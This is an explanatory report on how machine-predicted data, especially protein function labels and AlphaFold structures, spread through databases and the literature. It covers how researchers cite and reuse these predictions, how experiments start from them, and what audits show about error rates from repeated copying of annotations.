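# How machine-predicted scientific data spreads through the research record, and how to verify it

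## What is machine-predicted data, and how much of it is there?

Machine-predicted data are values that a model or a rule produces from other information, in place of a measurement. A public database may list the chemical reaction that a protein speeds up, or the protein's three-dimensional shape, even though no laboratory has ever worked with that protein. Scientists have long filled in missing values, but the current volume of predictions is newer. For protein structures, predictions now outnumber experimental results by roughly a thousand to one, and the two come in similar file formats and often appear on the same websites.

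Proteins are a good first example because biologists have predicted their properties for decades and have kept count of the predictions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions.

### One enzyme, from instrument to prediction

Suppose a team sequences the DNA of a little-known bacterium, and one of its genes encodes an enzyme. The sequencing instrument measures a signal, which is flashes of light in some machines and changes in an electric current in others. Software turns that signal into letters and joins overlapping fragments into a genome, so the published genome is a processed measurement. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) points out that biologists still count such data as experimental. That seems fair, since the letters depend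 on molecules that were in the machine.

The enzyme's own sequence is one step further from the instrument, because a program infers it from the DNA. The program finds where the gene starts and stops, then uses the genetic code to translate the DNA letters into amino acids. Usually nobody has isolated the protein. *Developing SCL2205*, a paper about a dataset for protein models, reports that more than 95% of the proteins in UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, come from translated DNA. The genetic code is well understood, so most of these inferences are reliable, but a program that misplaces the start of a gene will produce a sequence for a protein that does not exist in that form.

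Suppose the team measures how much of the enzyme the bacterium makes in forty cultures, and the instrument returns no reading for three of them. Software can fill the three gaps with numbers inferred from the other thirty-seven, a process called imputation. The three cultures were real, but their values were never measured, even though they look like the others in the table.

The enzyme's function is harder to determine, and biologists usually infer it from a related protein. A program searches for known proteins with a similar sequence and, if it finds a close enough match, copies the function to the new entry as an annotation, or label. Biologists call this homology transfer. It works because proteins that descend from a common ancestor often keep the same function, though not always. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias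 and colleagues, 2025) explains that a gene can duplicate and the two copies can develop different functions while their sequences stay very similar. Changing a few amino acids may be enough to alter which molecule the enzyme acts on.

An enzyme's label is often an EC (Enzyme Commission) number, a four-part code that runs from general to specific. In EC 1.1.3.15, the first number covers all enzymes that move electrons from one molecule to another. The second narrows this to enzymes that take the electrons from an alcohol group, and the third to those that transfer them to oxygen. The last number specifies the (S)-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, which act on one family of acids. A copied label can therefore be right about the general chemistry but wrong about the specific reaction, which someone who wants to engineer the enzyme needs to know.

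Finally, the team can use AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to predict the enzyme's shape. AlphaFold takes the amino-acid sequence and returns coordinates for the folded chain, along with a confidence score called pLDDT. The entire structure is predicted. For example, the home page of AlphaFold DB, the public collection of these structures, shows entry Q8I3H7, which has an average pLDDT of 85.57 out of 100. The note on the protein's function is hedged in words rather than scored: "May protect the malaria parasite against attack by the immune system."

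Measured data contain errors too, and a good prediction can easily be closer to the truth than a poor measurement. A crystal structure is itself a model that researchers fit to X-ray data with software. Pop and colleagues mention a receptor protein that was first mislabeled because researchers misread a real experiment. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues note that a protein may be capable of a reaction without being responsible for it in the living cell, so a successful test-tube experiment doesn't settle an enzyme's function.

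A measurement depends on the particular protein being studied, so it can surprise the person who makes it, whereas a copied label depends on what other proteins did. If an enzyme is the exception in its family, a copied label in its database entry won't show that.

A prediction also depends on its inputs staying correct. The structures that AlphaFold DB released in 2022 used protein sequences from April 2021. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human structures, about 3%, conflicted with UniProt's June 2025 entries. These conflicts arose because curators had changed the UniProt records, not because the model had failed.

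### The databases

Pop and colleagues divide biological databases by purpose. An archive keeps what depositors submitted, as they understood it at the time, and checks for errors only at submission. A knowledge base is supposed to reflect what biologists currently believe, so its curators must keep revising it. Many resources fall somewhere between. The distinction matters to anyone who downloads labels in bulk, because a label in an archive may accurately record what a depositor thought decades ago. Pop and colleagues warn that users without the right training may read such a label as current.

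The Protein Data Bank (PDB), founded in 1971, is an archive of protein, DNA and RNA structures that researchers have determined by experiment. RCSB PDB, the organisation that runs the archive in the United States, also operates a website, RCSB.org. According to Rose, Brown and colleagues (2026) in *RCSB protein data Bank*, the site shows predicted models alongside the experimental ones and adds annotations every week from about 50 outside resources. Users can choose whether to include the predictions in their searches.

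UniProt's central database is a knowledge base with two parts of very unequal size. Human curators review the entries in the older part, Swiss-Prot, which dates from 1986. By the mid-1990s sequencing was producing proteins faster than curators could read about them, and in 1996 a second collection, TrEMBL, began to take in the rest with automatic annotation. The two merged into one knowledge base in 2003, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) state in *UniProt* that a Swiss-Prot record can summarise either experimental findings or computational predictions. Expert evaluation is valuable, but the information in a reviewed record may not come from an experiment on that protein.

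BRENDA covers only enzymes. It started in 1987 as a collection of data that curators extracted by hand from publications, and manual curation is still its core. *BRENDA in 2026* counts 8,698 enzyme classes, 8,274 of them with official EC numbers. *BRENDA, the ELIXIR core data resource in 2021* explains that each value links to an organism, a publication and, where possible, a UniProt sequence. *Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence* recounts how BRENDA's developers added prediction algorithms, text mining and imports from other sources over the years. A figure from BRENDA could therefore have come from an experiment or from a program, and a careful user has to check which.

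Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) run AlphaFold DB, which takes its sequences from UniProt. The database has started to add predictions based on other predictions. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the addition of more than 361 million domain annotations, which mark the boundaries between a protein's compact units. Three deep-learning programs drew these boundaries on predicted structures. In October 2026 the database also added remarks about individual amino acids, which a language-processing model finds in publications. The database carries these remarks over from experimental structures to predicted ones. One page can therefore combine a predicted shape, predicted boundaries within it, and an experimental finding that a model extracted from a paper.

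### How much of the record is predicted

Most data on protein function is machine-predicted, but estimates of the exact share vary widely. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, citing work published in 2017, report that anywhere from under 0.5% to 15% of UniProt proteins are linked to experimental data. For enzymes, Pop and colleagues cite figures showing that about 214,000 UniProt proteins had a unique EC number in 2017, and that only about 7,000 of these numbers (3%) were based on an experiment. Computational tools supplied the rest.

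Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt, looks better, but its headline statistic is easy to misread. UniProt (2026) grades each entry only by the evidence that the protein exists. In the release of 4 November 2026, 21.2% of the 576,073 entries had evidence at the protein level, and 66.9% rested on similarity to other proteins. A protein that a laboratory has detected in a cell gets the top grade even if nobody has tested what it does.

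TrEMBL is several hundred times larger than Swiss-Prot. In its January release, UniProt (2026) listed 203,130,941 entries, of which 574,627 belonged to Swiss-Prot, so a curator had reviewed about one in 350. The number of automatic annotations grows in jumps. Bateman and colleagues describe a single extension of an annotation system that generated 9,141 new rules, which produced nearly 120 million new predictions. They also report that ProtNLM, a language model from Google, has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". By comparison, outside researchers had sent in 3,967 submissions from the literature over several years, which updated 3,504 proteins.

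Percentages like these need a date because the total has begun to shrink. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found about 200 million entries in UniProt's knowledge base on 20 January 2026, of which 58.8 million were marked for removal and 141.1 million would stay. UniProt had already removed another 125.9 million during 2025. It is removing near-duplicates, mostly from bacteria that laboratories have sequenced many times, and keeps the sequences in a separate archive. Since every Swiss-Prot entry stays, the latest removal by itself raises the reviewed share from just under 0.3% to about 0.4%. Anyone comparing percentages from before and after could mistake this rise for an increase in laboratory work.

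Some proteins lack even a predicted function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues estimate that 30% to 70% of the proteins in any given genome have no assigned function. Even in *Escherichia coli*, one of the most studied organisms, about a quarter of the proteins have no precise known role.

The counts are firmer for structures, but the ratio of predicted to experimental ones depends heavily on the source. Pop and colleagues reported that RCSB.org had five times as many AlphaFold predictions as experimental structures. By July 2026, Rose and colleagues put the totals at more than one million predicted structures and more than 250,000 experimental ones, or roughly four to one. However, the site carries only a selection of the available predictions. Those from AlphaFold DB cover model organisms, organisms that matter for global health, and Swiss-Prot, according to RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure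 Models (CSMs) at RCSB.org Updated from AlphaFold, ModelArchive*.

The full AlphaFold collection is far larger. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures for version 6, nearly a thousand for every entry in the PDB. The gap is wider when counted by protein, because the PDB holds many structures of the same popular proteins. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* show that in early 2026 only 83,087 distinct UniProt entries had an experimental structure of any kind, about one for every 2,900 predictions. Experimenters added 5,141 proteins to that list in 2025, while the version 6 update added 65.7 million predictions. Some predictions are for near-duplicate sequences, since AlphaFold DB took its sequences from the last UniProt release before the pruning began, but no plausible correction for duplicates would bring the number of predictions close to the number of proteins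 with experimental structures.

As early as 1998, Doerks, Bairoch (the creator of Swiss-Prot) and Bork wrote that software was the only way to cope with the flood of data, but warned that the programs "are also dangerous because they can currently introduce and propagate mis-annotations". Pop and colleagues, who quote the passage, think the concern may look overstated in hindsight. Biologists have since made a great many discoveries with these data, perhaps because errors cancel out or get lost in the volume, and perhaps because careful scientists check a label before relying on it. Pop and colleagues add that such checking is expensive, and that few people have tried to count the errors systematically. There is therefore little direct evidence that the concern was overstated.

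### Other fields

Biology differs from other fields mainly because it has public databases where someone can do this counting. Elsewhere, the predictions are more likely to be a column in a researcher's own spreadsheet. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) tabulates fifty examples from medicine, economics, politics and other fields. Where few deaths are officially registered, demographers ask caregivers to describe the final illness, and a model assigns a cause of death from the description. Economists use satellite images to estimate household spending and to count shipping containers in ports. Political scientists predict voters' race from their surnames when they have a list of voters but no record of race. Sociologists have used a model to sort the cars in Google Street View photographs by type.

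In each case, researchers then use the predicted value in place of an observed one in a further analysis, often a regression. For example, causes of death predicted by a model and causes of death from doctors' certificates can share a column. Salerno and colleagues note that in all their examples, researchers use predicted and observed data side by side without distinguishing them, although even accurate predictions can bias the result.

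## How do predictions get cited and reused?

A predicted structure in AlphaFold DB comes with two confidence scores. The pLDDT score gives the model's confidence in the local shape around each residue, and the predicted aligned error (PAE) gives its confidence in the relative positions of any two residues. A protein with two compact units on a flexible link can score well on pLDDT and badly on PAE, which means that each unit is probably right but their arrangement is close to a guess. Whether a later reader learns this depends on how the prediction is cited and reused.

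### Into other papers

In the simplest case, a background citation, an author mentions AlphaFold without relying on any particular structure. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) notes that the structures in AlphaFold DB lack experimental confirmation, but says that AlphaFold's outstanding performance "lends high confidence to these predictions". That may be fair on average, but it leaves out how widely confidence can vary within a single protein.

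Papers that use predictions in their methods are more likely to report the confidence scores, because the researchers have to decide which predictions to keep. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, describes protein designers who kept only designs with an average PAE below 10 between the chains. This filter raised their success rate 8 to 30 fold.

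The same review describes a prediction that biologists used as a hypothesis. They were studying midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. A version of AlphaFold for protein complexes predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a short strand of the target protein. When the team altered or deleted that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer bound them. Later authors can therefore cite both a prediction and an experiment for the mechanism.

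Figures are riskier because they can hide how uncertain a prediction is. *A shared mechanism for Bacteroidota protein transport and gliding motility* explains in its methods that its figures show the first-ranked AlphaFold 3 model in each case. This is a sensible convention, but readers cannot tell from the figures how much the lower-ranked models differed. AlphaFold DB colours its structures by pLDDT, a confidence score, and authors who recolour a structure to distinguish its parts remove that information. The recoloured image looks just like a drawing of a crystal structure, so readers need the caption to tell them that the structure is predicted.

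### Into databases and programs

Bulk downloads can leave out some of the information about a structure's uncertainty. Varadi, Bordin and colleagues (2023), in *The opportunities and challenges posed by the new generation*, point out that AlphaFold DB's ready-made archives, which covered 48 organisms and Swiss-Prot, contained the atomic coordinates but not the PAE. They did include the pLDDT scores, which AlphaFold writes into the same file as the coordinates. Someone who downloaded an archive could therefore judge how reliable the prediction was for each unit of a two-part protein, but not for the arrangement of the units. The PAE was available elsewhere, either one protein at a time or in a cloud dataset of about 23 terabytes.

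Databases built on AlphaFold DB often deal with uncertainty by filtering. CATH, which classifies the compact units of proteins by their evolutionary history, started with about 700,000 candidate units from AlphaFold's first 21 organisms. Varadi and colleagues report that filters for model quality and disordered regions cut this number by 49%. This removes the worst predictions, but it also reduces a graded score to pass or fail, so users have to go back to the original score to tell a unit that barely passed from one that passed easily.

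Other databases add information to the predicted structures. AlphaFill takes small molecules from similar experimental structures and places them into AlphaFold models, which contain only protein. Users see a molecule from an experiment in a predicted pocket. The pLDDT score covers only the protein, so the position of the small molecule needs its own measure of confidence. TmAlphaFold adds the position of the cell membrane, which it predicts from the predicted protein structure.

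A program that reuses a predicted structure may read the coordinates and ignore the confidence scores. Parts missing from the structure can also cause errors. Varadi and colleagues warn that AlphaFold models lack metal ions and other helper molecules, which can affect the results of P2Rank, a program that looks for places on a protein's surface where small molecules might bind. Developers also use predicted structures to train new models, according to *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025).

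Passing predictions to a program can work well if someone checks the output. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a team that was solving the structure of Mce1, a system that moves fats in mycobacteria, and found an unexpected extra protein in its data. The team traced the protein's rough shape, searched AlphaFold DB for a match and found a candidate called LucB. They then confirmed in the laboratory that LucB and the rest of Mce1 purify together.

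### Counting the citations

The largest attempt to follow AlphaFold 2 through the literature comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, assembled about 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures from 2018 to early 2025. Google DeepMind funded the work and supplied the list of topics that defined "structural biology", and its staff commented on drafts. The lab says it kept control of the methods and conclusions.

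The study starts from three core papers, which introduced AlphaFold 2, its version for protein complexes, and AlphaFold DB. A paper is "adjacent" if it cites any of the three, and "downstream" if it is linked to them only through other papers. Suppose one team uses AlphaFold to predict an enzyme's shape, a second team cites the first when choosing a mutation to test, and a clinical study cites the second team. The first team's paper is adjacent and the other two are downstream, though the clinical study may not mention AlphaFold.

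Ampudia Vicente and Richardson then sorted the citations by purpose, using labels from Semantic Scholar, a publication database. Its algorithm reads the text around a citation and labels the citation as background, a reference to a result, or use of a method. The algorithm needs open access to the full text, so only about 36% of the linked papers had labels. The researchers estimated the rest by resampling labelled papers from the same field and period and at the same distance from the core papers. They estimate that 68.1% of adjacent papers use AlphaFold 2 as a method, with a 95% interval of 67.4% to 68.8%. That interval seems too narrow, because it accounts for the resampling but not for the algorithm's mistakes or any difference between open papers and those behind a paywall.

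Ampudia Vicente and Richardson give two sets of totals. Their summary lists 550,000 linked publications, about 218,000 of them with methodological use, while the full version of the study lists almost 681,000 and 269,900. The smaller figures appear to come from an earlier run of the data, which an appendix lists as 32,810 adjacent papers and 514,348 downstream ones.

Most of the papers with "methodological use" are downstream. The full version counts 40,808 adjacent papers, so the 68.1% estimate implies that only about 28,000 papers cite AlphaFold itself for a method. The others cite a method in a paper linked to AlphaFold, and that method could be a laboratory technique unrelated to the prediction. The 218,000 figure therefore measures how far AlphaFold's influence may reach, not how many papers contain predicted structures.

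Clinical research usually cites the core papers only indirectly. The study found four clinical articles that cite them directly, 267 that cite adjacent papers and 5,758 that cite downstream papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to receive a clinical citation, but researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold showed no significant increase.

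Citation counts don't show whether anyone treated a prediction as fact. One author may write that a low-confidence model suggests a binding site, and another that "the structure shows" one, but each adds one citation to the total. The counts also miss some uses, because a researcher who has cited AlphaFold once may keep using its predictions without citing it again, as Ampudia Vicente and Richardson note.

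### Do predictions replace experiments?

The Innovation Growth Lab study found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% more experimental structures to the PDB than comparable structural biologists, and 49% more structures of proteins that had none before. For laboratories, the increases were 27% and 44%. These findings are the opposite of what would happen if, as some fear, laboratories stopped determining structures once a good prediction was available. Errors in the predictions would then be harder to find, because fewer people would be producing the measurements that could expose them.

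Ampudia Vicente and Richardson got these figures by comparing how each researcher's output changed after first citing AlphaFold with the change over the same period among similar researchers who had not cited it. They matched researchers on earlier publications, citations, location and field. They also looked at researchers who had adopted other prominent new methods in structural biology. Most of those groups showed no significant increase in submissions, which counts against the idea that productive scientists simply adopt whatever is new.

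The new structures were also less like the ones already in the archive. Among researchers who built on AlphaFold, the odds that a submission had a new overall fold were about 53% higher. Their structures tended to have worse resolution, perhaps because unfamiliar proteins are harder to work with. This fits the view that predictions help experimenters take on difficult proteins.

However, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that their study cannot establish that AlphaFold caused the increase. A crystallographer who has just collected good data has a reason to use AlphaFold and cite it, so the experiment may come first. Individual researchers who cited AlphaFold only as background also submitted more structures, and it's hard to see how a passing mention could have helped them. For laboratories, only methodological use was associated with an increase, which is easier to explain as an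 effect of AlphaFold. But the matching worked much less well for laboratories, with counterparts for just 13% of laboratory heads, compared with 86% of AlphaFold users overall.

The totals show no collapse in experimental work. CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2025) quotes an announcement from the PDB's managers that scientists had deposited more than 20,000 structures that year, a record of growth that they credit partly to AI modelling tools. In a preliminary look at US National Institutes of Health funding, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also saw no shift away from experimental structural biology. These findings are evidence against wholesale replacement of experiments by predictions. They provide little information about individual proteins, however, because none of these sources records when a laboratory skips an experiment because a prediction seems good enough.

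### When an experiment starts from a prediction

Additional experiments are a better safeguard if they are independent of the predictions, but many now start from a prediction. Kovalevskiy and colleagues found about 850 PDB entries up to January 2023 whose associated paper used AlphaFold. More than 60% came from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which builds a three-dimensional map from images of frozen molecules. The count includes papers that used AlphaFold for other purposes, so some of these structures may not have started from a prediction. It also covers only the first year and a half after AlphaFold's release. The main software packages have since made predicted starting models routine, so the number is probably much higher today.

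The risk is easiest to see in X-ray crystallography. A crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of spots, and the detector records how bright each one is. To calculate where the electrons are, a crystallographer needs to add up one wave for each spot:

ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos(2π h·x − φ(h))

Here ρ(x) is the electron density at point x, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and h labels the spots. The amplitude |F(h)| comes from the spot's brightness. The measurement loses the phase φ(h), which determines where the wave's peaks fall.

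In molecular replacement, the crystallographer estimates the missing phases from a model of a similar structure. Software tries the model in different positions until it accounts for the measured spots, then calculates phases from it and combines them with the measured amplitudes. The first density map therefore depends partly on the model and can reproduce its errors, a problem called model bias. If the model has a loop in the wrong place, the map may show faint density there, and the crystallographer may take this as confirmation.

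The problem of reusing predicted structures is much older than AlphaFold. According to *Using multiple computer-predicted structures as molecular replacement models*, 74% of protein crystal structures in the PDB came from molecular replacement, usually with an experimental structure of a related protein as the model. The first crystal structure solved this way with a program-built model dates from 2000, so crystallographers had developed defences against the problem well before the current predictions arrived.

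The first safeguard is to remove doubtful parts before starting. Software from Phenix, a widely used package, trims low-confidence regions from an AlphaFold model and uses the PAE to split the rest into units that it can place separately. *Project automation in CCP4 Cloud* describes a similar automatic procedure in another package. Both packages also convert pLDDT into an estimated B-factor, a measure of how blurred an atom's position is, so that uncertain atoms carry less weight. Later refinement adjusts the B-factors to fit the data, so the finished structure no longer contains the original scores.

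In *AlphaFold-assisted structure determination of a bacterial protein of unknown function*, AlphaFold predicted one unit of the protein with high confidence and another with only modest confidence. The team separated the two units and deleted the long link between them. They then used the high-confidence unit to find a solution for all three crystal forms.

The second defence is to rebuild the model against the data and test it on measurements that played no part in the fitting. Crystallographers set aside a small share of the spots at the start. They measure the disagreement between the model and the data as

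R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

where F_obs is observed and F_calc is calculated from the model. The value for the spots used in fitting is R-work, and the value for the reserved spots is R-free. If R-free is much higher than R-work, the model has probably fitted noise. R-free describes the whole structure, though, and one wrong loop in a large protein may hardly change it. Crystallographers therefore also delete suspicious regions, recalculate the map without them, and see whether the density comes back.

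*Crystal structure of the folded domains of Xrs2 from Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes several of these precautions used together. After a related experimental structure failed as a starting model for this yeast protein, the researchers generated several AlphaFold models and chose among them using separate nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. They cut back the side chains so that any density for those atoms would have to come from the data, then refined the structure over more than a hundred cycles. The final R-work (0.298) and R-free (0.312) were close. The map showed no density for the DNA, so the researchers left it out of the final model.

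There is also good evidence that predicted starting models usually lead to the correct structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test by Terwilliger and colleagues on 215 recent structures with experimentally determined phases. Those phases did not depend on a borrowed model, so the structures were a fair standard for comparison. Molecular replacement with an AlphaFold model worked for 208 of them, and automatic refinement then produced a high-quality model in 87% of cases.

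Cryo-EM images preserve the phases, so the map does not depend on a borrowed model in the same way. But when the map is too blurred to show atoms, the atomic detail can come from the prediction instead. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe work on the nuclear pore complex, the large gateway into the cell nucleus, in which researchers fitted AlphaFold models into maps with a resolution of 12 to 23 ångströms. Neighbouring atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. Researchers can use such a map to check the overall shape and arrangement of the parts, but the positions of individual side chains come from AlphaFold.

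The source of a starting model is usually on record. *SPRING licenses S1P-mediated cleavage of SREBP2 by displacing an inhibitory pro-domain*, a cryo-EM study, states in its methods section that the initial models came from AlphaFold DB and that the team then rebuilt and refined them. Someone who downloads only the finished coordinates could easily miss this.

Predictions can also correct errors in experimental structures, so a trace of a prediction in such a structure is not always contamination. Kovalevskiy and colleagues mention a cryo-EM structure in the PDB in which the depositors seem to have mistakenly shifted part of the amino-acid chain. A model rebuilt with AlphaFold's help agreed well with the original map.

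### How a claim hardens

A claim can gain authority through repetition when each author relies on the last and nobody returns to the original evidence. The best-known study of this process, *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009), predates AlphaFold. It examined a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscles.

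Greenberg, a neurologist, collected every English-language paper in the PubMed index that addressed the claim and traced where its support had come from. The resulting network of 242 papers and 675 citations showed three kinds of distortion. In citation bias, authors cite the supporting evidence and neglect the evidence against. In amplification, papers with no new data repeat the claim, which makes its support look broader than it is. In invention, the meaning changes, so that a hypothesis in one paper becomes an established fact in a later one. Together, these distortions gave the claim more authority than the experiments could justify.

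A predicted structure could come to be treated as established in the same way. One paper might call a binding site "predicted", the next might call it "proposed", and a third might just mention "the binding site". Greenberg's study is evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often. It covers one claim in one field, and that claim concerned laboratory findings. A predicted structure is also easier to trace than most hypotheses, because its entry in AlphaFold DB still labels it as a prediction and shows its scores.

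No one seems to have published a count of papers that present predicted structures as experimental ones. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson classified why authors cited AlphaFold, not how they described its output, and Kovalevskiy and colleagues counted PDB entries. A proper count would require reading the captions and wording in a random sample of papers, then following the later citations of each structure, much as Greenberg did by hand for the amyloid claim.

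## How does one wrong label spread through databases?

Database labels can also gain authority through repetition, mostly by software. Suppose a laboratory shows what protein A does and a curator records the result. A program then finds that a new protein, B, has a similar sequence, and copies A's label to B. Later, a program finds that B is the closest match to protein C and copies the label again. Biologists call this transitive annotation, because C's label comes from a protein whose own label was inferred. Pop and colleagues suspect that it is common, since most of the labels available for copying are also inferred.

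If the laboratory later finds that it was wrong about A, a curator can correct A's entry. B's entry usually contains a copy of the label with no working link to A, so the correction doesn't reach it. C's entry is even harder to fix because it may not mention A. Databases can then copy the old label from B or C to new proteins long after A's entry is corrected.

*Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* (Price and Arkin, 2024) describes what looks like such a chain. The bacterium *Herbaspirillum seropedicae* needs a certain transporter protein to grow on the sugar fucose. The protein's closest match in Swiss-Prot, with 80% of its amino acids identical, is labeled as a transporter of other sugars, including ribose and galactose. Price and Arkin found no experiment behind that label, and they think it came from two *E. coli* proteins that are only 44% to 47% identical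 to the Swiss-Prot protein. A program that copies the label to the *Herbaspirillum* protein makes a mistake despite the close match, because the label was probably already wrong for the Swiss-Prot protein.

### A simple model of repeated copying

Suppose that each copy is right 95% of the time, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that a wrong label never becomes right again by accident. The chance that a label is still right after n copies is then

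P(n) = 0.95^n

The chance that the label is correct falls to about 77% after five copies and 60% after ten. By the fourteenth copy, the label is more likely to be wrong than right. A user who looks up the protein usually cannot tell how many copies separate its label from an experiment.

The 95% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on how similar the two proteins are. Price and Arkin tested the accuracy of copying on 186 enzymes and transporters from 31 bacteria. They had worked out what these proteins do by disabling genes and seeing which nutrients the mutants could no longer use well. Copying the label of the closest match in Swiss-Prot gave the right answer for 46 of 47 proteins when the match was at least 80% identical. It was right 85% of the time between 50% and 80% identity, and 61% of the time below 50%. At 85% per copy, five successive copies would leave 44% of labels correct.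 These rates count vague or missing labels as errors and include mistakes that were already in Swiss-Prot, so they don't measure copying errors alone.

Similarity can also decrease along a chain. If B matches A at 60% of positions and C matches B at 60%, C may match A at as few as 20%. Each copy looks reasonable, but nobody would have copied the label directly from A to C.

The model's biggest weakness is that it doesn't account for errors clustering in families. If a thousand proteins each got their label through a separate chain of five copies, about 770 of the labels would be right. If all thousand labels descend from the same early copy, a mistake in that copy makes them all wrong. The average over many families could still be 77%, even though every label in some families would be wrong. Kunin and Ouzounis (2005), in *Clustering the annotation space of proteins*, warned that early errors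 could mislabel entire families.

The model also leaves out review. Curators check some labels before programs copy them, and some programs apply a rule that experts have written for a whole protein family, so every member is only one step from the evidence. Both practices keep chains short. But *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?* (Bell, Collison and Lord, 2013) points out that curators increasingly reuse existing annotations. A reviewed label can therefore be a copy too.

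### Right family, wrong reaction

The most common mistake is a label more specific than the evidence allows. Related enzymes often share a fold but act on different substances, so sequence similarity is better evidence for an enzyme's general type than for its exact reaction. In Price and Arkin's test, the closest match in Swiss-Prot gave the right general type for 95% of the proteins but an acceptable specific label for only 69%.

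*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known audit of such labels. The team chose 37 enzyme families that biochemists had already studied in detail, from six superfamilies, which are groups of related enzymes that share some chemistry but catalyse different reactions. They collected 7,255 sequences labelled with the names of these families in four databases: Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, the non-redundant protein collection of GenBank (the US sequence archive), and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways.

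Schnoes and colleagues counted a sequence's label as wrong if the sequence failed any of four tests. The sequence had to match the known pattern of its superfamily, match the narrower pattern of its family, contain the amino acids that the reaction depends on, and have a similarity score above a cutoff for that family.

Swiss-Prot had error rates close to zero for most families, far lower than the other three databases. In those three, the average error rate ranged from about 5% to 63% depending on the superfamily. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. The three databases often had nearly the same error rate for a given family, as one would expect if they held many of the same sequences with the same labels.

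In the GenBank collection, 85% of the wrong labels were too specific. One sequence was labeled "mandelate racemase", an enzyme that converts a molecule called mandelate into its mirror image. It failed the test for that family but passed the test for fuconate dehydratase, a related enzyme that removes water from a sugar acid. Schnoes and colleagues found 11 other extremely similar sequences with the same wrong label, so the mistake had probably spread by copying. Across the whole collection, 90% of the mandelate racemase labels were wrong.

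Labels can also become too specific when a word is left out. Some entries described a protein as "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which sounds like one enzyme that performs two reactions, but no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. The phrase names a domain, or compact unit, that occurs in many different enzymes, and whoever copied it left out the word "domain". A related problem affects proteins with several domains. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* (Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues, 2015) describes a unit that helps enzymes hold on to carbohydrates and is attached to many different catalytic units. A program may match only the carbohydrate-binding unit but copy the function of the entire enzyme.

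Almost none of the sequences deposited in GenBank in 1993 had a wrong label, but about 40% of those deposited in 2005 did. When Schnoes and colleagues went back to a random sample of 111 wrong labels, they found that 96% had not changed and that depositors had corrected only three.

Other laboratories later characterised 27 of the proteins experimentally, and the audit had classified 26 of them correctly. The high error rates don't apply to all proteins, because the superfamilies in the study were harder than average to label. Each contains close relatives with different functions. The audit also ignored hedges, so "predicted mandelate racemase" counted as an error if it was wrong, just as "mandelate racemase" did.

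Swiss-Prot's result also has limits. Silveira, de Melo-Minardi and colleagues (2014), in *ENZYMAP*, point out that about 70% of its labels for one family, adenosine deaminase, failed the audit. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated a much higher error rate for another set of curated labels, which used the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. They added errors at known rates, measured how much this harmed predictions based on similar sequences, and used the results to estimate how many errors were already present. By their estimate, 49% of the labels that curators had based on sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the others. This indirect estimate covers a different kind of label, so it doesn't contradict the audit, but it is a reason not to assume that curated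 labels are correct.

### Testing one enzyme class in the laboratory

Schnoes and colleagues checked labels by computer against existing biochemical knowledge. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested the proteins themselves, focusing on the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15, the (S)-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. BRENDA's 2017 release listed 1,058 different sequences in this class, but only 17 had been tested experimentally or had curated evidence. Fourteen of those 17 came from eukaryotes (organisms such as plants, animals and fungi), while more than 90% of the class came from bacteria.

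The sequences were surprisingly diverse for enzymes with the same label. About 79% of them shared less than 25% of their amino acids with the nearest characterised member of the class. Only 22.5% had the domain that every known enzyme of this type contains.

Rembeza and Engqvist selected 122 sequences that covered this diversity, ordered synthetic genes and put them into *E. coli*. Only 65 of the proteins dissolved well enough to test. The team gave each one six acids and checked for hydrogen peroxide, which forms when an oxidase passes electrons to oxygen.

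Of the 24 tested proteins that had the usual domain, 14 worked as expected. The 41 without it did not behave like members of the class. Six acted on only one of the acids, while true members typically accept several. Follow-up experiments showed that some of the 41 were dehydrogenases, which pass electrons to something other than oxygen. In total, the team confirmed four alternative activities.

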